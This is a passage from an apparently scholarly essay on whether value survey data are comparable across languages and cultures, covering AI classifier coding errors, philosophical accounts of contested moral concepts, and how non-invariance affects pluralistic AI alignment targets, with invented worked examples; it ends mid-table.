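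Current models are much more capable, so the study's accuracy results are out of date, but uneven errors would still distort percentages. When a coder has to choose one category per person, as Anthropic's classifier did for hopes, every answer wrongly left out of one category is counted in another. If "time freedom" and "life management" are each the true main hope of 20% of people, and the coder puts a quarter of the first group into the second, the results will be 15% and 25%.

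There is less evidence on languages other than English. Von der Heyde and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-4 could label social media posts in other languages, and another in which it was slower and less accurate than in English. Both involved simple judgements, such as whether a post was positive or negative. It is harder to decide whether a complaint about targeted advertising is about privacy, manipulation or neither.

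Anthropic's article on the interviews gives no accuracy figures for its classifiers. *Compacting* quotes the methods appendix as describing them as "hand-validated". In an unrelated study of emotional conversations with Claude, Anthropic reported agreement between human raters and Claude ranging from 84.3% for the type of conversation to 93.9% for requests to create content. To judge a comparison between regions, readers need figures like these for each major language, with separate counts of missed codes and wrongly applied ones.

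### How much error could explain the privacy gap

Claude coded surveillance and privacy as a concern for 17% of participants in Western Europe and 7% in East Asia, the lowest share of any region. With about 15,000 interviews in Western Europe and 10,000 in East Asia, chance differences in who took part would rarely change the ten-point gap by more than one point. Coding errors could change it by more, because interviewing more people doesn't reduce them.

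Sensitivity is the share of people with a concern who receive the code for it. Specificity is the share of people without the concern who correctly don't receive the code. Together they determine the percentage that a study reports:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 17% of participants in each region had the concern and the classifier's specificity was 0.98. False positives would then add 0.02 × 0.83, or about 1.7 percentage points, to the coded rate in each region. To produce coded rates of 17% in Western Europe and 7% in East Asia, the classifier's sensitivity, the share of concerned participants it detects, would have to be (0.17 − 0.017) / 0.17, or about 0.90, in Western Europe and (0.07 − 0.017) / 0.17, or about 0.31, in East Asia.

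A failure that large seems unlikely for languages as widely used as Japanese and Korean. Claude also coded cognitive atrophy, the fear of losing one's own thinking skills, for 18% of East Asians, above the global figure of 16.3%, so it was not missing concerns in East Asian interviews generally. It would have had to miss privacy in particular, which is possible if East Asians tended to describe privacy in ways the codebook's examples don't cover.

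Moderately lower sensitivity in East Asia would leave most of the gap. With specificity at 0.98, a sensitivity of 0.70 there would imply a true rate of about 7.4%, and even a sensitivity of 0.50 would imply only about 10.4%.

The gap is more vulnerable to coding errors. Most people in both regions did not receive the privacy code, so wrongly assigning it to even a small share of them adds many false cases. The table shows three ways that regions equally concerned about privacy could produce the observed 17% and 7%.

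| What differs | Western Europe | East Asia | True rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, with specificity at 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 17% |
| Specificity, with sensitivity at 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 7% |
| Share of concerned people who mention it, with perfect coding | 34% | 14% | 50% |

In the second row, the classifier gives the privacy code to about 12% of the Western Europeans who aren't concerned about privacy, for instance because it treats any criticism of large technology companies as a worry about data. That is still a serious error, but it requires a difference of 11 percentage points in specificity, compared with 59 in sensitivity for the first row.

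The last row involves no coding error. People have many concerns and mention only a few, so the share who raise privacy could be well below the share who would say it concerns them if asked. Anthropic's question may have widened this gap by asking what would go against each person's own vision. East Asians were the most likely to hope for personal transformation (19%), and losing the ability to think for oneself is a more obvious threat to that hope than surveillance.

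The calculation therefore makes it unlikely that the classifier simply failed to recognise privacy concerns in East Asian languages, but it doesn't show that East Asians care less about privacy. The participants also don't represent their regions, since they all used Claude and agreed to an interview about AI.

### Correcting the percentages with a hand-coded sample

Researchers can estimate a classifier's errors by having people code a random sample of the same transcripts. Rearranging the formula then gives the true rate:

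true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In an invented example, readers of the relevant languages code 500 East Asian transcripts and find a privacy concern in 60. The classifier finds 30 of those 60 and also applies the privacy code to five of the other 440. Its sensitivity is therefore 0.50 and its specificity about 0.989. Correcting the observed rate of 7% for these errors gives (0.07 − 0.011) / 0.489, or about 12%.

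A simpler calculation gives the same answer here. The readers coded 12% of the sample as concerned about privacy and the classifier coded 7%, so researchers can add the five-point difference to the classifier's rate for the whole region. Statisticians call more general versions of this method prediction-powered inference. Although the classifier missed half the cases, using its codes for the other 9,500 interviews reduces the margin of error to about 2.3 points, from 2.8 with the 500 hand-coded transcripts alone.

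The sample has to come from the population whose rate researchers want to correct. If they had measured a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 on English transcripts alone, they would have "corrected" the East Asian rate from 7% to 5.7%, further from the 12% that readers of the original transcripts would find. Hand-coding 500 interviews in each of 70 languages would take 35,000 readings. A more realistic plan is to sample the main languages in each region and avoid detailed comparisons for the rest.

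Researchers could also translate a set of answers into another language and have the classifier code both versions. If the classifier codes a worry about tracking as privacy in German but not in Japanese, language is affecting the result. The translation may have changed the meaning, so someone fluent in both languages should check any answers whose codes differ.

All of these corrections assume the human codes are correct, which is reasonable at a kappa of 0.91 and much less so at 0.49. If two careful readers disagree about which answers express a concern, the classifier's sensitivity depends on whose codes are used, and so does the corrected percentage. Researchers can have the readers discuss their disagreements and rewrite the codebook, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale recommend. If readers from different countries still interpret a code differently, researchers can report the percentages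 under each interpretation.

Hand-coding also can't recover concerns that people never mentioned. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a second analysis of the interviews, acknowledges that its measures depend on what people happen to mention and recommends confirming the findings with surveys that ask directly. Direct questions reintroduce response styles, but using both methods with the same people shows how much mentioning something differs from valuing it.

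PRISM already allows such a check for truthfulness. Before using the models, participants also rated the importance of eight qualities from 0 to 100, including whether a model "produces factual and informative responses". If people who did not mention truth in their written answers rated this quality almost as highly as those who did, the 49% would mostly reflect how many people thought of truthfulness while writing.

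## Different values or different meanings of the same word

Nearly half of the PRISM participants asked for truthfulness, but some wanted the consensus of experts and others wanted unpopular facts. They may disagree about what truthfulness requires, or they may be using one word for different things. A failed invariance test between two countries leaves the same question open. Philosophers have several accounts of how disagreeing about a value differs from using a word differently, and these are easier to compare on a single case.

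Suppose a city uses an AI system to divide 100 hours of home care a month between two residents. Ines can't get out of bed without help, and Omar needs someone to do his shopping. Most people in group A say the fair division is 50 hours each, while most in group B say 80 for Ines and 20 for Omar. In a survey, both groups give the same answers to questions about bribes and favouritism, but group A agrees much more than group B that "a fair system gives everyone the same number of hours". With enough respondents, an invariance test would flag that statement.

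If the groups seem to disagree about fairness, they can both be right only if they mean different things by the word. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) gives a simple example of people talking past one another. Jones says "The national president is a crook" and Smith says the national president is not, but they come from different countries and mean different presidents. "Fair" could work like this if it meant "equal" in A's language and "suited to each person's needs" in B's.

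### One value applied in different ways

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls separates the concept of justice from conceptions of it. A conception is a set of principles for assigning rights, duties and benefits, and the concept is the role that all such sets share. People with different conceptions can still agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims. They disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper.

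Ronald Dworkin used the distinction between a concept and a conception of it in a 1972 essay for The New York Review of Books about how judges should read the vague clauses of the US Constitution. He imagines a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but if a child later convinces him that something he never considered is unfair, he will say that his instruction covered it all along. He wanted the children to follow the concept of fairness, not his own conception of it.

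On this account, A and B share a concept and disagree about whether Ines's illness is a good reason to give her more hours. But "arbitrary" and "proper" are so vague that almost any rule could fit Rawls's description. A society that divided care by caste could accept it too, if its members thought caste was a relevant distinction. The account explains how two groups could disagree about one value, but it doesn't help much in finding out whether they do.

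Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, tries to distinguish a dispute about one concept from a confusion between two. He imagines a game like skittles without points or judges. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction, and others on height, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they think it plays the game best. A critic could object that the teams are just good at different things, and that the argument would end if everyone noticed this.

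Gallie's answer is that the teams are competing for the same title if they all learned to play by imitating the same earlier team, which he calls the exemplar. The exemplar did several things well at once, and its admirers weighted them differently. He gives seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

- it credits someone or something with a valued achievement
- the achievement has several parts
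- people can reasonably rank the parts differently
- the standards can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict
- each side knows that others contest its use of the word
- all sides accept the authority of an original exemplar
- competition between them plausibly helps to develop what the exemplar achieved

Social justice is one of Gallie's examples. He thinks it has only two popular descriptions: rewarding merit, and cooperating so that everyone who takes part has the necessities of a worthwhile life. B's view is close to the second. A's rule of equal shares fits neither, so there are probably more than two.

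Whether two groups contest the same concept depends on whether their histories give them a common exemplar. Two political parties that both admire the founders of their country's health service have one, but two countries with separate traditions may not. Gallie applies this condition loosely to democracy, accepting as an exemplar a long tradition of revolts and reforms, or even several independent traditions that are similar enough. Nearly any two societies could find an exemplar that vague, so the condition no longer separates contested concepts from confused ones. Published guidelines give people who write AI policy a more definite exemplar, but most survey respondents have probably never read them.

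### Words whose content is local

Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage "thick" because they describe and evaluate at once. Calling an act treacherous implies that it betrayed someone's trust and usually condemns it. "Wrong" is thin because it condemns an act without describing it. The Chinese word *yīnsī*, which means a shameful secret, is thick, and so is "fair" if Wierzbicka is right that the English word implies voluntary dealings under shared rules.

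Williams thought that thick concepts depend on a way of life. An outsider has to understand why the people who use such a concept care about the distinction it draws in order to apply it correctly to new cases, but doesn't have to share their concern. A list of past cases may not be enough, because the cases may have little in common except that they matter to those people in the same way.

Suppose B's closest word to "fair" comes from a custom in which neighbours share food and labour and give most to the sick. Calling the 80/20 division "fair" would then mean roughly that this is how good neighbours share. People in A may have no such concept. When they call 50 hours each fair, they neither accept nor reject what people in B said. On Williams's account, the groups have different concepts, and a survey that translates both words as "fair" hides this difference.

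The philosopher R. M. Hare held that a thick word can be split into a neutral description and an evaluation. If so, researchers could describe B's custom in neutral language and ask people in A whether they approve of it. Williams and John McDowell doubted that a neutral description is always available. Researchers could partly test this for a particular word by giving outsiders a written definition and checking whether they classify new cases as well as insiders do. If they do, the description probably doesn't depend on sharing the insiders' point of view.

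### When the words track different things

A researcher might find that A calls shares "fair" when they are equal and B calls them "fair" when they match need. Horgan and Timmons have argued since 1991 that, for moral words, such a difference in use is not good evidence of a difference in meaning.

They were attacking a theory they found in the work of Richard Boyd and David Brink. On this theory, "good" refers to whatever natural property regulates people's use of the word, much as "water" refers to H₂O even when the speaker knows no chemistry. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had imagined a Twin Earth whose lakes hold a different liquid, XYZ, that seems just like water. He concluded that "water" means something different there, so someone from Earth who says "water is H₂O" and someone from Twin Earth who says "water is XYZ" can both be right.

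Moral Twin Earth repeats the experiment with moral words. On Earth, "right" tracks the properties picked out by a theory based on consequences. On Moral Twin Earth, people also use "right" to evaluate actions and institutions, but it tracks the properties picked out by a theory based on duties. Horgan and Timmons think visitors would clearly translate one word by the other and argue about what is right. If moral words worked like "water", the two communities would mean different things by "right" and would not really be disagreeing. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the disagreement is real and that the properties a moral word tracks can't fix its meaning.

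By this reasoning, A and B disagree as long as both use their word to settle how people ought to divide things. But the argument is weaker for "fair" than for "right", because "fair" is more descriptive. The more descriptive a word is, the more a difference in what people apply it to counts as a difference in meaning.

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, accepts that people have the intuition but denies that it is evidence. Competent English speakers can use English words to communicate, coordinate and collect information. They don't need to know which similarities in use would give an English word and a word in an imaginary language the same meaning. Children learn "right" and "wrong" early, and it is implausible that they acquire a field linguist's skills in the process. Dowell compares meaning to the notion of a biological process. Scientists decide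 whether two processes are of the same type by which classification explains the most, and nobody would expect untrained people's opinions to settle the question.

Dowell's objection seems right about imaginary languages. It also means that a researcher's own sense that A and B "obviously disagree" is poor evidence. The objection is weaker for real languages, because some people speak both and have used both words to reach agreements and settle quarrels. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (Merli, 2002) objects instead that the example is underdescribed and loses its appeal once someone fills in the details. The example of A and B is also underdescribed, since a few more facts about how they use the word could change which description seems natural.

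A practical conflict would remain even if the two words differed in meaning. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a reply to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows everything about what is right and what is "right" in the local sense. She still has to decide which to act on, and she cannot settle that with a theory of meaning. Similarly, the city can establish that 50/50 is fair in A's sense and 80/20 is fair in B's, but it still has to decide how many hours to give Ines.

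### How much agreement interpretation needs

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson imagines watching a ketch sail past while a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in the position of the smaller one. The friend may have misjudged where the smaller mast is, or he may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he probably uses the word differently.

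What people say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean, and a listener can observe neither directly. Davidson argued that the listener must first assume that the speaker is right about most things, at least by the listener's own standards. Only then can the listener work out what the words mean and identify particular mistakes. If an interpretation makes nearly all of someone's beliefs false, that is a reason to reject it. Davidson later extended the argument to values.

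Survey researchers make a similar assumption when they choose anchor items. A and B agree about bribes and favouritism, so Davidson's argument supports translating B's word as "fair" and concluding that the groups disagree about what fairness requires. If people in B also used the word for bribes and favouritism, a different translation would be better.

Davidson doesn't specify in this argument how much agreement is enough. He wrote that no general principle or evidence can force someone to attribute a difference to beliefs rather than concepts. Assuming agreement is also risky, because researchers from A who expect B to share their values may translate B's words in a way that hides a real difference.

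### Evidence that would separate the readings

Some of this evidence is easy to collect by asking people for their reasons, as Behr and colleagues did in their web probes on civil disobedience. If people in B say that Ines has a stronger claim to the hours, and people in A say that both residents pay the same taxes, both groups are discussing what the residents are owed, which suggests that they share one concept. If people in B give only reasons about kindness, their word is probably broader than "fair".

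Asking for reasons can also show that the groups share the same values and meanings but disagree about the facts. People in A may think that residents exaggerate their needs and that equal shares are the only safe rule. In that case, they would accept 80/20 if they trusted the assessments. But people don't always know why they hold an opinion, so researchers should vary the facts as well as ask for reasons.

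They could say that a doctor has confirmed both residents' needs, or that Ines and Omar are equally ill. If people in B apply their word according to need, they should switch to 50/50 when the needs are equal. If the groups agree about a wide range of cases and disagree only where needs differ, they probably share a concept and dispute one point within it. If their answers differ unpredictably across many cases, a difference in meaning becomes more likely.

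Another method, which David Chalmers proposed in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), is to remove the disputed word. If two people no longer disagree about anything once neither may use the word, their dispute was only about the word. A survey could test the word "fair" this way by asking a random half of each group which division is fair and the other half which division the system should make. The table shows invented results.

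| Share choosing 80/20 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Which division is fair? | 30% | 75% |
| Which division should the system make? | 65% | 80% |

The gap between the groups falls from 45 points to 15. Many people in A seem to think that need should decide the matter but don't count it as part of fairness, perhaps because they see it as compassion. Most of the apparent disagreement would then be about what "fairness" covers, not about Ines's hours. If the gap had stayed at 45 points, the groups would disagree about what to do, and defining the word more carefully would not help.

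Researchers could randomly assign bilingual people to answer the questionnaire in one of the two languages. If those answering in one language accept an 80/20 split as "fair" and those answering in the other reject it, the word accounts for some of the difference. It may not account for all of it, because a language can also bring to mind its speakers' customs.

Willingness to revise is harder to interpret. Gallie describes a wavering supporter who changes sides after seeing one team play especially well. The performance doesn't convert the other supporters, but they recognise its merit. To look for the same recognition, researchers could show some people in A the best argument for 80/20, then ask whether they have changed their minds and whether the argument is relevant to fairness. People who find it relevant but not strong enough are probably disputing one concept. If they see it as sad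 but nothing to do with fairness, that suggests they mean something different by the word, or at least have a much narrower conception of it. A control group should read an irrelevant argument, since some people will give way to any argument out of politeness.

Refusing to change one's mind is weak evidence that two people mean different things by the same word. Horgan and Timmons discuss a dispute between Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick, who thought that all government welfare spending, including spending on public schools, was wrong. Both had thought carefully about the implications of their views, and neither seemed likely to convince the other. It would be strange to conclude that they had misunderstood each other's words.

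Much of the data used in AI alignment contains none of this evidence. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a substitute for values, and 91% named no specific group whose values the AI should follow. These figures are approximate, and pairs of coders agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values (kappa = 0.22). Every paper in the sample cites at least one of four well-known works, three of which are about training models on human preferences or feedback, so the high share of preference-based papers is unsurprising.

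Smart and colleagues also classed 66% of the papers' accounts of values as "thin" and 3% as "thick", though coders agreed on this classification only 53% of the time. The terms come from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, for whom a thick description includes the social context that gives an action its meaning, so the result isn't about thick concepts in Williams's sense.

In a typical preference dataset, a person reads two answers from a model and picks the better one. Like the second row of the table, the dataset records a choice without the word "fair" or a reason. If a rater picks the answer that recommends 80 hours for Ines, a developer can't tell whether the rater thought the division was fair, thought it was kind, or just found the answer better written.

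## What non-invariance would mean for pluralistic alignment targets

An alignment target is a description of values or preferences that developers train or test an AI system to match. Many developers build their targets from survey answers, which may not be comparable between populations. How much this matters depends on what developers want the system to do when people disagree.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three possible targets. Suppose a user asks an AI model whether schools should read pupils' chats with an AI tutor. In the user's country, 60% of people say no, 30% say only with the parents' consent and 10% say yes.

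- **Overton pluralism**, named after a political term for the range of acceptable opinions, means presenting every reasonable answer, which here could be all three.
- **Steerable pluralism** means following a chosen perspective, such as one that puts privacy first.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as the population does, so the model would say no about 60 times in 100.

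Sorensen and colleagues argue that common training methods may be poorly suited to pluralism because they implicitly fit the model to an average preference and treat disagreement as noise. These methods could still move a model towards Overton pluralism if users prefer responses that cover several views. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that commercial pressure for consistent, scalable products favours a single set of responses.

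| Use of the data | What must be comparable |
|---|---|
| Matching one population's answers | Nothing across populations |
| Ranking populations by how well a model fits them | How answers reflect values in each population |
| Covering the reasonable answers in several populations | How researchers sort answers into views, and what people count as reasonable |
| Steering by a label | What the label means to the user and the model |
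| Averaging over populations | The zero point and unit of each population's scores |

### Matching, ranking and pooling populations

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the distributional goal as

P_M(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ P_H(*y* | *x*, *g*)

where the model M should give answer *y* to question *x* about as often as the people H in group *g* do. Both sides refer to the same question and the same group, so no other country is involved. If Japanese respondents tend to choose the midpoint, the model should reproduce that habit when it answers for them. This is useful for predicting survey results. A developer who wants to know how carefully to protect Japanese users' data also needs evidence that the answers reflect concern about privacy in Japan, but still doesn't need invariance between Japan and Germany.

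Comparing the model's fit across countries does require it. One common score for a pair of answers on a scale with *k* options is

1 − |*y*₁ − *y*₂| / (*k* − 1)

Suppose a model always answers 4 on a seven-point scale. In country A, half of the people answer 2 and half answer 6. Each answer is 2 points from the model's on a scale that spans 6 points, so the average agreement score is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. People in country B have the same opinions, but 40% of them choose 4 whatever they think. The score there is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.80, so the model seems to represent B's values better than A's.

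Models do sometimes behave like this. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries and scored them with this formula. All six moved closer to the human answers on average, but partly by choosing the most popular option or, on questions with ordered answers, a middle one. Their answers also varied much less across cultures. People score 37.9 on a measure of this variation, while the original models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 and every fine-tuned model scored below 11.

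Pooling populations can hide a model's errors even when the answers are comparable. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose an option, and a model reverses the two figures. It matches the pooled share of 50% but is wrong about both groups. If the groups also understand the option differently, the pooled share is hard to interpret.

### Covering the reasonable answers

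Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They suggest surveying people, grouping similar answers, asking which are reasonable, and keeping those with enough support.

This target is a list of views, so it depends on how researchers group the answers, not on small differences between averages. If they put "divide the care hours equally" and "give more to the sicker resident" under "be fair", the model may present two views as one.

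Using the same support threshold in every country can also produce unequal results. Suppose a view needs 20% support to make the list, and 15% of people in each of countries A and B consider it reasonable. In B, a tenth of the others call any view reasonable out of politeness. Measured support is then 15% in A and 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10, or 23.5%, in B, so the view makes the list only in B.

Researchers have little evidence on how large such effects are. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and found four that tested Overton pluralism against people's views. All four treated their respondents as a single population.

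### Steering by a label

In steerable pluralism, the model has to interpret a label such as "fairness" the way the user does. Suppose a user asks a model to put fairness first when dividing 100 hours of home care between Ines and Omar, and Omar needs less help. If the user means division by need, but the model learned the word mostly from people who use it to mean equal shares, it will recommend 50 hours each. That follows the instruction under the meaning the model learned, but the user wanted Ines to get more hours.

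A fairness setting that works well in a language model in English might have a different effect in Korean. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) cites research showing that value concepts in language models can vary across languages and transfer unevenly between them. If two countries' fairness questions fail an invariance test, that is a warning that the setting could have different effects, but a passed test doesn't rule this out, because the model was not one of the groups tested.

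The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group that works on how to describe values to AI systems, argues that one-word values are too vague for users to know what a model aims for. A model trained to be "helpful" might aim for the user's long-term flourishing or for a less trustworthy kind of helpfulness.

A change in the model's behaviour does not by itself show that steering worked. When the label names a population, Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring, before and after steering, how far the model's answers are from that population's answers. For a label like "fairness", a developer could ask people who chose it whether the model's responses to several cases are what they wanted.

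Numerical settings reintroduce the problem of response styles. A user who avoids the ends of scales may set privacy to 5 out of 7 and get less protection than an equally concerned user who sets it to 7. Letting users choose between sample responses instead would reduce this problem.

### Averaging over two populations

A single averaged target depends most on scores being comparable across populations. Suppose a developer gives two populations equal weight and ranks privacy and fairness by their average importance.

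| | Privacy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Population A | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Population B, as measured | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Average | 4.20 | 4.15 |
| Population B, corrected | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Corrected average | 4.10 | 4.15 |

Privacy ranks first on the measured scores. But if a translation inflated B's privacy score by 0.2, fairness should rank first, and a model trained to favour privacy whenever the two conflict would have the wrong priority.

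Averaging halves B's error, so any inflation above 0.10 reverses a lead of 0.05. With 20 equally weighted countries, an error in only one country would have to exceed one point to reverse that lead. But adding countries helps only if their errors are unrelated. If ten of the 20 had the same error, anything above 0.10 would again reverse the lead.

A response habit that raised both of B's scores by 0.2 would not change their order. An error that affects only the privacy score could change it, such as an unusually strong translation of the word "privacy". If that word appears in every privacy question, the translation could raise all the answers together, and an invariance test of those questions would probably not detect it.

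Unequal loadings can also reduce a population's influence. Suppose population A rates privacy 0.2 points above fairness, and population B truly rates fairness 0.3 points above privacy. If both populations count equally, fairness should lead by 0.05 on average. But if 40% of people in B choose the midpoint for both questions, B's gap shrinks to 0.18 and privacy leads by 0.01.

Developers often ask people to choose between two responses instead of rating them, but these choices have a similar weakness. Suppose people in A prefer privacy as strongly as people in B prefer fairness, but people in B choose half as consistently. In the choice model used for the four-country experiment on AI principles, with a preference strength of 1, 73% of people in A and 38% in B would choose the response that protects privacy. The pooled share is 55%, so training on the pooled choices would favour privacy even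 though the two preferences should cancel out.

Even perfect invariance between A and B would not fully justify the ranking. Comparing 4.20 with 4.15 assumes that a point on the privacy question is worth the same as a point on the fairness question. A more demanding privacy question could lower privacy scores equally in both populations and reverse the ranking. Developers can avoid this assumption by asking people what should happen when privacy and fairness conflict.

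### Targets built from value surveys

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built a training dataset from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with the European Values Study and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept the 41 of the survey's 59 question groups that concern how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing. They then had language models turn the answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries into about 500,000 examples. Each example contains a request for advice, a response that fits the person's survey answers and one that conflicts with them.

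Agarwal and colleagues defend their use of the World Values Survey by citing its trained interviewers, standard questionnaires and nationally representative samples. They report no invariance test, although other researchers have found that the survey's measures often fail such tests. They did check whether a statistical classifier could tell which of five countries a person came from. It was right 89.4% of the time using the original answers and 78.0% using the generated examples, compared with 20% by chance. They take this as evidence that people in these countries have distinct values, but a classifier could also recognise a country by how the questions were translated or by respondents' habit of choosing the midpoint.

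Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of the five countries, so the training did not require comparing countries. Bias could still have entered when language models wrote the training examples, which are all in English. If those models treated a middle answer as a mild opinion in every country, they would have understated how strongly people who choose the middle out of habit hold their opinions.

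The main evaluation relies more on comparable scores. Another language model used a 1-to-7 scale to rate each version's responses to 900 dilemmas on nine cultural dimensions. Agarwal and colleagues compared these ratings with national scores from GLOBE, a study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India).

This comparison assumes that a 5 from the rating model means the same as a 5 in the managers' questionnaire, in every country. The GLOBE scores of any two of the five countries differ by an average of 0.49 points per dimension, so a bias of 0.2 points would be about 40% of a typical gap. The trained versions differed from one another by 0.09 points, or 18% of the gap between the countries.

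Agarwal and colleagues also asked people in three countries which of two responses was more typical of their own country's values. Participants chose the trained model's response over the original model's 72% of the time in India and 71% in Japan, but the 58% in Brazil was not clearly above chance. These judgements don't depend on comparing one country with another, so they are better evidence that the training worked. However, the test used only the dilemmas where the two models' scores differed most, and the Indian and Brazilian participants were mostly young men.

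Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, used the same two surveys as "ground truth" for testing models in four languages. They calculated the share of people in favour on each topic and checked whether the model ranked the topics in a similar order. An answering habit that affects every topic equally does little harm to this ranking within one country. But they also pooled all speakers of a language, and then everyone in the surveys, which requires answers to be comparable between countries. They mention in passing that some scholars doubt this comparability, but they don't test it.

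Wightman and colleagues discuss the problem more directly. They used the European Social Survey and noted that earlier researchers had found metric invariance for its questions about Schwartz's values. Their score requires more than metric invariance because it uses the distance between a model's answer and each person's raw answer. A higher intercept in one country changes that distance even if everyone's values stay the same. The analyses they describe are group averages, reweighting and prediction models, none of which tests invariance.

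In one study, a person's country explained about as much of the variation in alignment scores as 15 social characteristics together, including education, income and religion. Differences in values between countries could produce this result, but so could differences in translation or in how people use the answer scale.

A model's own answers may also be unreliable or missing. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), two of twelve models refused to answer some questions, so they had no position on a map of cultural values.

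### Asking for reasons instead of ratings of labels

Some researchers ask people what a good response to a particular request would contain. For *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four responses to a request, then rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. One request came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. The criteria included warning him about the legal risks and objecting morally to discrimination. A survey of principles might group both under "fairness".

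The criteria are more specific than labels, but words like "neutral" can still be unclear. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was a neutral tone that neither praises nor condemns the practice, and another was to point out patriarchal power dynamics. People may disagree about whether a response can do both.

The ratings also leave room for response styles. One version of the dataset keeps all the usable criteria, and a criterion contributes

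average rating × (number of raters)^¼

to the score of a response that satisfies it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10. Only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it, so one person who gives their own criterion a 10 has as much influence as those 16 people. Someone equally committed who avoids extreme ratings and gives it a 5 has half as much.

Testing for this would be difficult with the current data. An average of about 17 participants rated or wrote criteria for each request, fewer than one per country. Researchers could instead attach the same few criteria to many requests and test whether those criteria work the same way across countries.

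A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible criteria per request, favouring those with the highest average ratings. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants, so it has some of the weaknesses of an averaged target.

In a follow-up study, both returning participants and new ones from 31 countries preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, so the criteria are of some use for people who didn't write them. The scores could still predict poorly in some countries, which a pooled figure wouldn't show.

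Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, reject averaging people's values altogether, arguing that values depend on circumstances and improve as people learn, and that an average loses both kinds of information. They had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans about how a model should respond to one of three difficult requests, including a Christian girl's question about abortion. GPT-4 asked participants what they pay attention to when they make similar choices, then summarised each answer on a "values card".

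The cards separate meanings that a single word combines. For "honesty", they include one about matching claims to the strength of the evidence, one about avoiding misunderstanding and one about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. A survey question about the importance of honesty would not distinguish them.

GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers recorded a link between the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links, and 89% of participants considered it fair.

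Participants could still tend to agree even though they didn't use a seven-point scale for these judgements. If 40% truly think a change was wise, and 30% of the rest say yes because the story is persuasive, 58% will say yes and the link will appear. Researchers could check for this by showing some participants a story about the opposite change. Anyone who approves of both changes is probably responding to the storytelling.

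The word "wiser" could also mean different things in different cultures, as "fair" does. People in one country might call a change wise because it reflects more experience, while people elsewhere might call it wise because it respects tradition. GPT-4 also wrote the cards and the stories, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that model bias could affect their method. Since all the participants were American, the study can't show whether the method works across countries.

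Both projects make labels less ambiguous but move much of the comparability problem to the rating of criteria in one case and to judgements of wisdom in the other. This is still an improvement, because specific criteria are easier to check. Researchers can show people in two countries the same response and ask whether it "warns the user about legal risks". If the researchers asked whether it was "fair", they would be unsure what any disagreement was about.

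### Whether imperfect data are better than none

Developers could reply that they have to release a model with some set of values, and that flawed global data are better than the default. Agarwal and colleagues cite many studies showing that language models disproportionately reflect Western values by default. They also compared two ways of adapting a model to India with the same amount of training data. Examples based on survey answers reduced the error by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for examples based on invented Indian characters. This is some evidence that real answers help, although GLOBE's scores may have their own biases.

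*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on emancipative values, takes this approach. It acknowledges that Welzel's index fails invariance tests across countries, and cites the argument that requiring strict invariance is too restrictive. The index may be good enough to show that a model is closer to very emancipative societies than to much less emancipative ones, but not to rank similar countries by how closely the model matches them. A benchmark could also report the index's questions on divorce, abortion and homosexuality separately, since those were more comparable across countries.

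A calculation shows when the reply is right. Suppose countries' true averages differ from a model's default with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the survey's biases are unrelated to those differences. The table gives the average squared error of three policies, ignoring sampling error.

| Standard deviation of the bias | Keep the default | Use the survey score | Move part of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
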